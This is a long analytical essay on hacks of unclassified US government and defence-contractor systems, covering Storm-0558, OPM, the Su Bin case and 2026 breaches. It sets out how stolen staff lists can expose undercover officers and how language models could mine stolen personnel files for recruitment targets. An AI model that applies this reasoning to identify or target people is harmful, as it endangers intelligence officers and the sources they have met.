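Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key as it was being made and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 the company published what it called the most probable explanation. In this account, a system that signed consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and produced a "crash dump", a snapshot of a program's memory that engineers use to find faults. Staff then moved the dump, which contained the key, from an isolated network to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network, where the hackers could have reached it through an engineer's account.

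By November 2023 Microsoft had told the board that this account was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Even then, it said its leading hypothesis was that operational errors had let key material leave the secure signing environment.

If that hypothesis is right, the theft began with a failure of Microsoft's own separation. The company kept its signing system apart from the network where staff did ordinary work, but its procedures at the time did not forbid moving crash dumps between them. Storm-0558 did get into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. But the hypothesis, though plausible, is unproven. Microsoft had no logs of the key leaving, and it linked the two intrusions mainly because it knew of no other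 break-in by the group.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies, which had adopted stronger controls after earlier attacks on identity systems. Google, for instance, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject forged ones.

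### What a reader learns from unclassified email

Nobody has published the stolen messages, so the best evidence of their value is what such mailboxes normally hold. Officials told The New York Times that the White House's unclassified system routinely held schedules, exchanges with ambassadors, discussions of personnel moves and legislation, and some debate about policy.

A stolen schedule can do more than put the travelling official at risk. If a commerce secretary's calendar shows three meetings with chip companies in the week before a trip to Beijing, Chinese officials who read it can guess what she will raise. A cancelled meeting or a late change of venue can also reveal something, particularly to someone who sees it the same day.

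Email about a negotiation may reveal what each side would accept. An ambassador might tell Washington in an unclassified message that a joint statement would be welcome but that the visit can succeed without one. If the other government read that message, it would know it could refuse the statement without ruining the visit. The review board thought some of the mailboxes stolen in 2023 likely contained information about American diplomatic and economic policy towards China. It also thought the hackers had prioritized valuable, time-sensitive material.

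Aggregated over a few months, the address lines also show who drafts policy, who has to approve it and whom a senior official consults first. An intelligence service can use that to choose which people to approach or whose mailbox to attack next.

Stolen mail also makes phishing more convincing. A hacker who has read a conversation can reply from a participant's account, mention last week's meeting and attach a fake copy of the revised agenda everyone is expecting. The phishing email that let hackers into the White House network came from a real State Department account. When Microsoft disabled the stolen key in 2023, Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing the owners of the mailboxes it could no longer access.

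The break-ins also disrupted work when departments had to shut down their email. In November 2014, the State Department was trying to remove hackers from its system while American officials were in Vienna for nuclear talks with Iran. The disruption was so severe that officials gave one another, and some reporters, their personal email addresses, and the department could not monitor those accounts.

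### Phishing of defence workers

Russian hackers also mainly targeted personal accounts when they tried to hack people who build American weapons. In 2018 the Associated Press analysed about 19,000 lines of phishing data created by Fancy Bear, a Russian group that also broke into Democratic Party accounts before the 2016 election. The data, collected by the security company Secureworks, was incomplete and covered March 2015 to May 2016.

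The reporters identified at least 87 people who worked on drones, missiles, rockets, stealth fighters, cloud-computing platforms and other sensitive projects, according to Press Herald. Some worked for small companies and others for Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing. The Christian Science Monitor's *US reexamines cybersecurity after Russian hack* reported that most did classified work, yet as many as 40 percent clicked on the hackers' links, which would be about 35 people.

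Some of the 35 who clicked may have stopped before typing in a password, and the reporters could not establish what the hackers took. But the click rate suggests that people who handle secrets at work are not especially wary at home. The hackers mostly targeted personal Gmail accounts, according to The Times of Israel's *Russian hackers exploit weakness in US cyber defense*. An employer's security team can't watch those accounts. An engineer's personal email might contain messages from colleagues, a CV that lists projects, or a document sent home to finish over the weekend.

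Charles Sowell, a former senior adviser in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reviewed the list of targets for the Associated Press and was on it himself. He said that the programmes involved some of the most advanced technologies, and that a compromise would damage the country's competitive advantage and defence.

### The argument that the separation did its job

Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, defended keeping the networks separate after CNN's report on the White House break-in. He said that the White House kept sensitive national security information on a separate classified system, which he did not believe the hackers had compromised. He also said that staff had instructions to "act as if information could be compromised" on the unclassified system, as quoted in Hackett (2015), *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system*. On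 this view, the government expects breaches of the unclassified network, and the design works if they do not reach the classified one.

The record supports Rhodes on that narrower point. The hackers spent months inside the State Department's network and fought the NSA to keep their access, yet nobody has reported that they crossed to a classified network. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) cited a report that an allied spy agency had taken over surveillance cameras in the hackers' workspace and was watching them, which would have given American intelligence a better chance than usual of finding out if they had reached JWICS. The review board's account of the 2023 theft likewise describes stolen cloud email but mentions no entry to a classified network.

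White House officials went further and said that the hackers had collected no classified information, which is harder to accept. If classified facts were as common as in Hillary Clinton's work emails, about one email in 270, then about 220 of the 60,000 emails taken from the State Department in 2023 would contain some. Diplomats may well have been more careful by then, so this is only a rough estimate. To support the broader claim, the government would have to identify the stolen messages and have the relevant agencies read them, as the FBI did with Clinton's. It has not published such a review for the White House break-in or the 2023 theft.

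CBS News reported that the attack on the Joint Staff had "no real intelligence value" because the network was unclassified. The conclusion may be right, since the Pentagon cut the network off quickly and the hackers appeared to want disruption more than information. But the network's unclassified status is a weaker reason for it, because the White House network was unclassified too, and investigators thought that intrusion serious enough to meet about it almost daily for several weeks.

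Rhodes's argument also depends on staff keeping sensitive material off the unclassified system, but by officials' own description, they didn't. The president's private schedule was there because drivers, schedulers and press staff needed it, and many of them could hardly have worked from a secured room.

### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The systems held the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. Pentagon rules required anyone handling such data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft's engineers worked all over the world, and the company thought hiring enough Americans to replace them would be too expensive.

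It hired "digital escorts" instead. When a system needed work, an engineer in China and an escort in the United States met on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud. This satisfied the rule because the person entering the commands was an American with a security clearance.

The escorts often couldn't judge what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour, listing a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as "nice to have". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said the escorts "would have no idea" if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious.

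Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and said the escort provided "a recording and a witness". Those safeguards would help investigators after an attack more than they would prevent one. The Defense Information Systems Agency said that the Pentagon used escorts only in "select unclassified environments".

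The concern with this arrangement was that Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and an engineer would find it hard to refuse them. A Chinese intelligence service might then have had a regular route into the Pentagon's unclassified cloud without stealing any key. ProPublica did not find that anyone had attacked the government this way.

Microsoft said it had told the government about escorts. But ProPublica obtained a copy of the security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025 and found that it did not mention China or foreign engineers. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in its cloud for civilian departments, including Justice, Treasury and Commerce.

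Within days of the first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers should "NEVER" maintain or access them. According to ProPublica, he announced in August a letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had left anything in the code. His department, however, said that escorted engineers from some countries might still be an acceptable risk.

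New Pentagon rules in September 2025 limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries". The rules also require escorts to understand the technology they supervise, and companies to log every command, according to ProPublica. In December Congress and President Trump put the ban into law, and it covers anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Engineers elsewhere can still do the work under escort. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

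## Background-check files and other unclassified government databases

Between July 2014 and March 2015, hackers copied background-check files on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. American officials blamed China, at first mostly in private. The files were on an unclassified system, but they described many of the people the government trusts with classified information. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing because of the theft.

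A stolen personnel database can stay useful for decades because a person's relatives, debts and fingerprints change slowly or not at all. Stolen email goes out of date fairly quickly, since a negotiating position matters less once the talks are over.

### What the files contained

People who apply for a US security clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire that is 127 pages long according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to an OPM announcement carried by the Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing, the stolen records covered addresses, schools, jobs, relatives, acquaintances, and health, criminal and financial history. Some also included investigators' findings from interviews. The reports often recorded whether an applicant had sought help for a mental health condition, used illegal drugs or got into financial trouble through gambling (Krebs on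 Security, 2016).

The government asks these questions partly to find out whether somebody could bribe or blackmail the applicant, which a foreign intelligence service would also want to know.

Not everyone in the files had sought a clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) reports that 19.7 million of the 21.5 million people affected had applied for a background investigation, some of them for jobs with no access to secrets. The other 1.8 million were mainly applicants' spouses and partners. The hackers also took the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in their forms online.

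They took other OPM data too, in stages:

| When | What the hackers took |
| --- | --- |
| By March 2014 | Manuals and information about OPM's computer systems |
| July to August 2014 | Background-check files on 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | Personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees |
| From March 26, 2015 | Fingerprints of about 5.6 million people |

In July 2015 OPM said that about 1.1 million of the stolen records included fingerprints. It later raised the figure to 5.6 million.

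### Two hackers and one eviction

The fullest public account of the theft is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican staff. According to Krebs on Security's summary of the report's timeline, the government's computer emergency team told OPM on March 20, 2014 that data was leaving its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder, whom the report calls Hacker X1, for a while to learn what he was after.

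On May 7, while OPM was watching X1, a second intruder, Hacker X2, logged in with the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks. X2 installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to return. Later that month OPM saw X1 install keystroke-recording software on the computers of several database administrators. X1 was getting close to the background-check files, so on May 27 OPM removed him from its network in an operation it called the "Big Bang".

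The agency was confident that the operation had worked, and it had worked against X1. But X2 was still inside and copied the background-check files that summer. OPM found the first sign of X2 on April 15, 2015, more than eleven months after X2 had logged in.

The manuals probably helped the hackers. A training case study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes them as a roadmap of OPM's computer systems and key users. The hackers may also have taken data that nobody knows about. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quoted a committee staff member as saying that the United States would probably never know what data the hackers had touched during a period of about 17 months.

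According to Federal News Network, the House report attributed the 2014 intrusion to a hacking group called Axiom and the later thefts to another called Deep Panda, based on malware and methods seen in earlier attacks. Security researchers usually link both groups to China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in June 2015. He was more careful that September at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2015), where he distinguished between where an attack came from, who was at the keyboard and who gave the order, and said the government had different degrees of confidence about each. China rejected the accusations as neither "responsible nor scientific".

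The committee staff concluded that OPM could have prevented the theft and that its leaders had ignored repeated warnings from the agency's own inspector general. OPM did not require two-factor authentication for remote logins until early 2015, although federal agencies had long been supposed to have it. It requires something besides a password, such as a code from a device, so X2's stolen credentials would not have been enough. OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2015, the least of the 24 agencies listed in the report's appendix.

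According to Infosecurity Magazine, House Democrats objected that the report included too little about contractors, whose security requirements they considered inadequate. Their objection had merit, since X2 got in with a contractor's login. But OPM decided what a contractor could access with only a password, so their objection strengthens the case against the agency more than it weakens it.

### Why the files were on an unclassified system

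People applying for a first clearance can't fill in the form on a classified network because they aren't yet cleared to use one. OPM collected their answers through a web-based system called e-QIP. Investigators, many of whom worked for contractors, then had to check the answers with former neighbours and employers. Keeping all this on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, would have meant giving classified terminals to a large workforce whose job was interviewing members of the public.

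A single form would also be hard to classify. It might show that a man once lived in Ohio, owes money on a car and has a sister in Taipei, details that are private but hardly state secrets. Officials could perhaps have classified the whole collection under the rule on compilations in Executive Order 13526. They would then have had to explain why the collection was Secret when millions of its subjects, who did not necessarily hold clearances, had written parts of it.

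The intelligence agencies kept some of their data apart in Scattered Castles, their own database of people with sensitive clearances. OPM reportedly tried to take it over and create a single system for the whole government, but the agencies refused because they feared this would make the data easier to hack. According to the Congressional Research Service, OPM began sending information on active clearances to Scattered Castles in fiscal year 2014, though it was unclear whether OPM received any data in return. Officials denied that the theft had affected Scattered Castles.

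Separating the networks seems to have protected the intelligence agencies' own records. The CIA also did its own background checks instead of using OPM, so thieves would not find its officers' files among the 21.5 million, although the missing files could identify them as CIA officers.

### How an embassy staff list can point to intelligence officers

Many CIA officers abroad work under "official cover", meaning they work at an embassy and pose as employees of another agency, such as the State Department (RANE, *The CIA confirmed the hacking of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, 2015). A real State Department employee would normally have a background-check file at OPM, but a CIA officer posing as one might not.

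Embassies tell the host government which diplomats they are sending, so it can compare that list with OPM's files and look for names missing from the files. HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* reported that American officials privately described this method.

To see how much the comparison could reveal, suppose that an embassy lists 200 people as State Department staff, and that 12 of them are really CIA officers with no file at OPM. The other 188 are genuine, but files are missing for about 5 percent of them, or nine people. Their last investigation might have been before 2000, they might have changed their names, or the hackers might have copied the database imperfectly.

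| | File found | File missing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine State Department staff | 179 | 9 | 188 |
| CIA officers under cover | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 179 | 21 | 200 |

A name picked at random from the staff list has a 6 percent chance of belonging to a CIA officer (12 out of 200), but a name without a file has a 57 percent chance (12 out of 21). A counterintelligence service doesn't need proof to decide whom to follow, so it can watch those 21 people closely instead of spreading its surveillance over all 200.

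More records can narrow the group further. If old staff directories show that seven of the nine genuine employees have worked at other embassies for years, but clear none of the CIA officers, 14 names remain, and 12 of them are CIA. This is an example of aggregation, since neither the staff list nor any OPM file mentions the CIA. A security officer could not have found the danger by reviewing the files one at a time, because it was the absence of files that exposed the officers.

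The method works badly if the thief has only part of the database, because many genuine diplomats will be missing from it too. An agency that expects the comparison can also create ordinary-looking files for its officers, but it must do so before the theft.

### The withdrawal from Beijing

On September 29, 2015, The Washington Post reported that the CIA had pulled a number of officers out of the embassy in Beijing. Its anonymous sources, current and former officials, called the move a precaution. The CIA declined to comment. CNNMoney (2015) reported that intelligence officials also thought NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency staff in China were at risk.

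This is good evidence that the CIA thought the comparison could work, but much weaker evidence that China had made it. Earlier that month Clapper had told a House committee that the theft was a significant counterintelligence threat but that there were no signs yet of "nefarious" use of the data, according to DW's *After cyber-hack, US fears for spies' security* (2015). Either way, the withdrawal hurt the CIA's work, because officers who had left Beijing could no longer meet sources there.

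A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the damage was manageable, mainly because the United States knew about the theft and what the hackers had taken, so it could limit the losses and perhaps even use the theft to mislead China. The commentary also said that the CIA was skilled enough to cope.

Knowing about the theft helped, since the CIA could hardly have withdrawn people otherwise. But the government knew less than the argument assumes. Clapper told senators that the intelligence agencies did not know specifically whose records the hackers had taken, and House investigators later found that nobody would ever know the full extent of the theft. Withdrawing an officer also doesn't protect the Chinese citizens he had already met, because China, if it identified him, could search years of surveillance records for them.

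The stolen fingerprints could cause harm for even longer, because an undercover officer can get a new name and passport but can't change his fingerprints. The Congressional Research Service warned that a foreign service might use the prints to find out who undercover officials really were. For example, someone who joined the CIA after an earlier government job might have had prints on file at OPM under his real name, and a border scanner could match them years later.

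Some also worried that the hackers had changed records as well as copied them. A source in the intelligence agencies asked Krebs on Security whether the intruders could have granted clearances to people already working for them. No evidence suggests that they did. Separation usually focuses on stopping secrets from getting out, but a false clearance in an unclassified database would have let a spy enter the classified side with a valid badge.

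### "Honorable espionage work"

In June 2015, Michael Hayden, who had directed both the NSA and the CIA, called the theft "honorable espionage work" and the records "a legitimate foreign intelligence target", The Hill's *Ex-CIA head* reported. He said the shame belonged to the United States for failing to protect the files. *Michael Hayden* (Wittes, 2015) quotes him as saying that, given the chance, he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records without thinking twice or asking permission.

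Clapper said much the same while still in office. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he told a conference that June. At the September hearing he called the breach "a form of theft or espionage" rather than an attack, and said that American agencies also practised cyberespionage and were "not bad at it". He added that people in glass houses shouldn't throw stones. Senator John McCain, who chaired the committee, asked whether it was fine, then, for China to steal America's most important secrets, and called the idea "astounding". Clapper replied that he hadn't said it was a good thing.

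The two men were relying on the US government's long-standing view that states may spy on each other's governments for national security but should not steal trade secrets to help their own companies. By that standard, the OPM theft was permissible. Senator Kelly Ayotte objected that China would carry on if it saw no response. Her argument about deterrence may well be right, but it doesn't show that the files were an improper target.

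If Hayden and Clapper were right, the government should have expected the theft. It knew what it would have done with a similar Chinese database, so it could estimate how much China would spend or risk to get the American one. Yet it based the level of protection on the sensitivity of a single file, and left the whole collection with the agency with the smallest cybersecurity budget on the list.

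OPM improved its security. By June 2016 it had told the committee that all users had two-factor authentication, that only government-owned computers could connect remotely, and that new software blocked Social Security numbers from leaving the network without permission. The committee recommended that federal agencies move towards "zero trust", in which a system keeps checking users and devices even when they are inside the network. These measures make an unclassified system harder to steal data from, but they don't separate it from the internet.

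### FBI, CIA and State Department systems in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, hackers got into several more unclassified or widely shared databases at American security agencies. Officials have not publicly blamed a foreign government for any of the four breaches below.

| System | Who is blamed | Official response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI job site (September) | ShinyHunters, a criminal group, claimed responsibility | The FBI said it was investigating |
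| FBI National Crime Information Center (November) | Nobody named | The FBI did not respond to press questions |
| CIA and ODNI open-source intelligence system (November) | Nobody named | No effect on classified systems |
| State Department payment system (disclosed in December) | Nobody named | The system is unclassified and processes no classified information |

The FBI job site is the closest parallel to the OPM case. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) reports that ShinyHunters allegedly took information on every FBI employee. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some of the exposed analysts work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. The FBI data gave people's roles directly, whereas in Beijing a foreign service would have had to infer them from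 missing files.

Police have since arrested several people in the investigation, among them a Canadian cybersecurity expert. Arrests can't retrieve copies of the data, though, and a criminal group may sell what it steals to anyone. A state that wanted the FBI's staff list may have been able to buy it instead of breaking in.

The National Crime Information Center is the database that American police use to check for outstanding warrants, fugitives and missing people. Sources told CNN and the Associated Press that hackers attacked it on November 19. President Trump said he had been briefed, that the breach was "not good", and that it might expose investigative files about him. Local, state and federal agencies all use the database, so the FBI could not put it on a classified network without cutting off most of its users. A foreign service with access might be able to check whether the police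 were looking for one of its agents. Nobody has said publicly whether the hackers copied such records.

Five days later, The New York Times reported a breach of a system that the CIA and ODNI use to search public and commercial information, such as news, satellite images and paid data feeds. A CIA official said there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network" but that classified systems were unaffected, as quoted in Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). An ODNI official also said the breach had not disrupted classified systems.

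In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that the system's news stories and images are not secret, but an adversary could see what analysts were searching for and learn the agencies' priorities and blind spots. For example, if an analyst requested images of the same small port four mornings in a row, the searches would reveal the agencies' interest in it.

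Moving the work to a classified network would not easily prevent this leak. A search sends a question out to the internet, and the question itself may be sensitive. Under the "no write down" rule, an analyst on a Top Secret network couldn't send it. Agencies can hide their questions by downloading large amounts of public data and searching it on the classified network, but the copy immediately starts to go out of date. Bernstein pointed out that these systems have to stay open to the public internet to do their job.

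The New York Times and Nextgov reported that the hackers had allegedly used ARTEX, a Chinese-made platform that connects a large language model to tools for breaking into networks. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) notes that neither agency has confirmed this. Even if they do, the platform's Chinese origin would be poor evidence of who used it.

In late November, hackers broke into SHIFTS, the State Department system that pays for housing, schooling, transport and salaries at embassies, and the department shut it down. The system was still offline on December 7, according to *State Department, major international companies hit by cyber attacks* (Robinson, 2026). A department official said staff had noticed the breach quickly and patched the vulnerability. Nobody has said whether the hackers took any data. *State Department probes hack of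 unclassified diplomat payment system* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible.

Like the OPM files, the payment data could help a foreign state identify intelligence officers posing as diplomats. According to NBC News reporting summarised in ThreatRoundup's *State Department Confirms Hack of the System That Pays Its Diplomats* (2026), SHIFTS holds information on people and organisations with no public link to the State Department. It also handles payments for CIA, FBI and Defense Department staff abroad, according to the same reporting, relayed in Faisal's *US State Department Shuts Down Global Payment System After Cyber Breach* (2026). If the records show which agency's budget covers each flat, they could expose a supposed diplomat whose rent comes from another agency's account, even if the CIA keeps the officer's real job on a Top Secret network.

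Official assurances about classified systems are probably right in these cases, since similar ones after the Russian email intrusions of 2014 and 2015 have held up. Statements about how much a hacker took from the unclassified side deserve more caution. OPM believed it had cleared its network in May 2014, and its first count of stolen fingerprints was too low by a factor of five. The same caution applies to the anonymous source who told CyberScoop, on the day the breach became public, that the exposure of the CIA and ODNI system was "limited."

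### Whether AI makes bulk data more valuable

An analyst who spent an hour on each of the 19.7 million applicants' stolen files and worked 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 10,000 years to read them all. An intelligence service with ordinary staff would have to search for a few things, such as gambling debts or relatives in a particular city, and leave most of the text unread.

A language model could read the whole collection for about $2 million, assuming ten cents a file, which is a small sum for a large intelligence service. The biggest gain would probably come from free text. A database search can find applicants who declared bankruptcy, but it is much worse at finding one whose former manager told an investigator that the applicant felt cheated of a promotion. A model can also help decide whether two records with slightly different names describe the same person, which matters when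 someone combines data from several thefts.

An intelligence service that held both the OPM files and the stolen FBI data could start with an analyst who works on China, find the clearance form she filled in twelve years earlier, and read about her debts and her relatives abroad. It wouldn't need AI to match one unusual name, but matching thousands of common names across records with old addresses and married names used to take a lot of people.

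But the data already had much of this value before AI. The embassy comparison needs only two lists and a spreadsheet, and the CIA thought it dangerous enough in 2015 to move people. That same year, before language models could have read the database, Senator Ben Sasse wrote that China might have the largest spy-recruiting database in history.

Errors also limit what a model can do with a very large collection. Suppose a model is used to find people who might agree to spy, and it wrongly flags only 1 percent of those who wouldn't. Across 19.7 million applicants, that produces almost 200,000 false leads, and approaching the wrong person can expose the recruiter. Among 200 embassy staff, the same error rate produces about two false leads. AI is therefore most useful to an intelligence service that already has a narrower list, like the one the FBI theft may have provided.

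The ARTEX reports cover AI that helps hackers get into a network, not AI that reads what they take, so they leave the question open. No public evidence shows that China has used language models on the OPM files, but whoever holds them has very likely tried, since trying takes little effort and the victim can't detect it. Clapper called the theft "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years". The passage of time supports his view, since an applicant who was 25 when the hackers copied her file is now 37 and may be senior enough to be worth approaching.

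## Weapons designs and military logistics on unclassified networks

Hackers were already taking military research from unclassified American networks almost twenty years before the OPM theft. US military and government networks, universities and research institutions began detecting the break-ins in 1996, according to *The Hunt for the Dawn of APTs*, published by the Russian security company Kaspersky. In 1998 the FBI and the Defense Department opened a large investigation known as Moonlight Maze. The hackers, apparently based in Russia, downloaded military technical research that included missile guidance programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. One victim was the Army Research Laboratory, and an FBI memo (1999) describes investigators' trip to Moscow to help find out who was responsible.

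The Clinton administration insisted that firewalls would have kept the hackers from also reaching a classified network, but other sources in *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyerwar'*, a press report from the time, were less sure. An intelligence official admitted in the same report that classified data often "lurk" in unclassified systems. If so, the hackers could have found some without breaching a classified network. Much of the evidence is still classified, so the public record doesn't settle whether they breached one.

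### Su Bin and the Chinese military hackers

The evidence about a later theft is much better, because the United States prosecuted one of the people involved, Su Bin, and published some of his emails. Su was a Chinese businessman who lived partly in Canada and owned Lode-Tech, a small Beijing company that sold equipment for aircraft wiring. It also distributed products for an American manufacturer that supplied military aircraft and missile programmes. Carr (2014) argued in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC* that these business relationships put Su in an excellent position to spot data worth stealing.

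From 2008 to 2014 Su worked with two hackers in China, whom prosecutors identified as military officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* describes how they chose their targets. In December 2009 Su emailed one of the hackers a list of American executives and their positions, under the subject line "Target". Three days later he sent email addresses and four names connected with a European company. Lists like these are useful for phishing, but the agreement does not explain how the hackers got in.

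Once the hacker had access to a company's computers, he sent Su lists of the files he could see. On January 21, 2010, he sent lists of files on the C-17, a Boeing military transport aircraft, and asked which files were important. A few days later Su returned a list 1,467 pages long, with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow. At least 19 of them had "test" or "testing" in their names, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

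The hacker could copy almost anything on the servers but didn't know what an aircraft engineer would want. Su knew, and he also translated stolen documents into Chinese and showed some of the C-17 files to experts in China.

| Aircraft | What the court papers describe | What it could give a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-17 transport | Technical orders (official manuals) and other files from Boeing | How the aircraft's systems work |
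| F-22 fighter | Pictures of a training presentation on the device that ejects missiles from inside the aircraft | Enough detail to reverse-engineer much of the device, according to the engineer who wrote it |
| F-35 fighter | The flight test plan, which took nearly 60,000 hours of work | How the makers planned to test the aircraft's performance and limits |

The size of the theft is uncertain. Courthouse News, citing the original criminal complaint, reported that the hackers took 630,000 C-17 files, or 65 gigabytes. In later sentencing papers, prosecutors referred to one hacker's claim to have stolen 85,000. The F-22 presentation was more than 140 pages long, and the FBI showed its author five images.

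Nothing in the court papers shows that the hackers got into a classified network. The government described the stolen files as proprietary and export-controlled, which means that sending them abroad requires a licence. Su wrote that the material on one American project, which prosecutors called only "Project A", had the highest classification his group had seen in any US military documents. But his report asked for support to go on collecting, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, and the plea agreement describes the same information as subject to export restrictions.

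According to Carr's summary of the complaint, the hackers collected stolen data on computers outside mainland China, and then somebody carried it into the country in person rather than sending it over a network.

Carr concluded in 2014 that the two men were hackers for hire who chose targets to suit their customers' research priorities. Prosecutors later established a closer connection to the state. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems*, the group addressed reports to the Second Department, the intelligence arm of the Chinese military's General Staff Headquarters. But Su admitted he had hoped to make money by selling the data, so the operation was partly a business.

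Police in Canada arrested Su in July 2014. He pleaded guilty in March 2016, and that July Judge Christina Snyder sentenced him to 46 months in prison and a $10,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and his lawyers for 30. The two officers appear in the plea agreement only as unindicted co-conspirators.

### The Navy's Sea Dragon missile

In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a Navy research organisation in Newport, Rhode Island. The Washington Post reported the theft that June, citing unnamed American officials. Investigators blamed a division of China's Ministry of State Security in Guangdong province, according to SecurityWeek, a security news site.

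Some of the data concerned Sea Dragon, a project to develop a submarine-launched supersonic anti-ship missile, as Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) reported. The Pentagon had said little about the project publicly except that it adapted existing military technology. The hackers also took signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. Such libraries generally describe the signals that radars and other equipment emit, so that crews can identify them.

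Officials described all of this material as highly sensitive, but it was on the contractor's unclassified network, and the hackers took it in one theft. The officials also said it could count as classified if aggregated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Raid US Contractor for Submarine Tech*. But a contractor's engineers might add correctly marked files for years without any official reviewing the whole collection.

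The Navy's public response was mostly about procedure. A spokesman said companies had to notify the government of a cyber incident that might affect networks holding controlled unclassified information (ClearanceJobs, *China Steals U.S. Submarine Information*, 2018). That rule helps the Navy find out what it has lost and perhaps change its plans, but only after the attacker has the data.

The evidence for the Navy contractor breach is weaker than in the Su Bin case. It comes from anonymous officials, most of the news coverage repeats a single newspaper report, and no court papers or file lists are public. The Navy did not name the contractor. No one reported that the hackers had reached a classified network, and they had less reason to try when so much was on the unclassified one.

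### Why suppliers keep such data on connected networks

A modern weapon has so many suppliers that connecting them all to a classified network would be difficult. When the Pentagon wrote its current cybersecurity rules for suppliers, it estimated that the rules would apply to about 221,000 companies, of which about 82,000 would handle controlled unclassified information (CUI). Only about 12,500 contractor facilities are cleared for classified work.

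Suppose an aircraft maker wants bids for a hinge on a landing gear door and sends the drawing to 30 machine shops. The shops can open an unclassified drawing that afternoon, but to receive a Secret one, each needs a facility clearance, cleared staff, approved storage and a computer that can hold Secret files. Because 29 of them would pay for this without winning the order, many would probably not bid. The government would have fewer suppliers and a more expensive hinge, even though the drawing might reveal nothing important.

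Companies also have to share data with one another throughout a project. Lockheed Martin, which led the F-35 programme, shared technical information with partners and subcontractors under confidentiality agreements. When the FBI showed Lockheed engineer John Korstian the stolen flight test plan, he recognised text from the plan he had written but also found pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist when he finished his version in 2001. The hackers had evidently obtained a later document based on it. Prosecutors acknowledged that they didn't know whose computers some of the stolen files had come from, partly because so many companies worked on the same projects.

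People who operate and maintain a weapon also need information about it. The F-22 presentation was for training maintenance staff, and the C-17 manuals were for people who fly and repair the aircraft. Many of those manuals carried a notice that limited distribution to the Defense Department and its contractors. Such notices are rules for employees who handle the files and don't prevent a hacker from copying them.

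Classifying more of this material would protect some of it, but would take time and money that the Pentagon has mostly chosen not to spend. That choice is reasonable for the design of a hinge, but much harder to defend for a submarine unit's electronic warfare library, which fewer people need and an enemy could use directly.

### What China gained

The court papers show that Chinese military officers obtained the files, that Su translated some of them, and that the group thought the data would help China. One report predicted that the data would "allow us to rapidly catch up with U.S. levels", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35 Stealth Jet Secrets*. But the hackers were describing their own work to people they hoped would pay for more of it, so the report is better evidence of what they wanted than of what Chinese engineers later achieved.

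The same article describes an NSA document, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, according to which China took a total of more than 50 terabytes of data from American defence and government networks, including details of the F-35's radar modules and engine. The document is good evidence of a much larger theft, but it doesn't show what China did with the data either.

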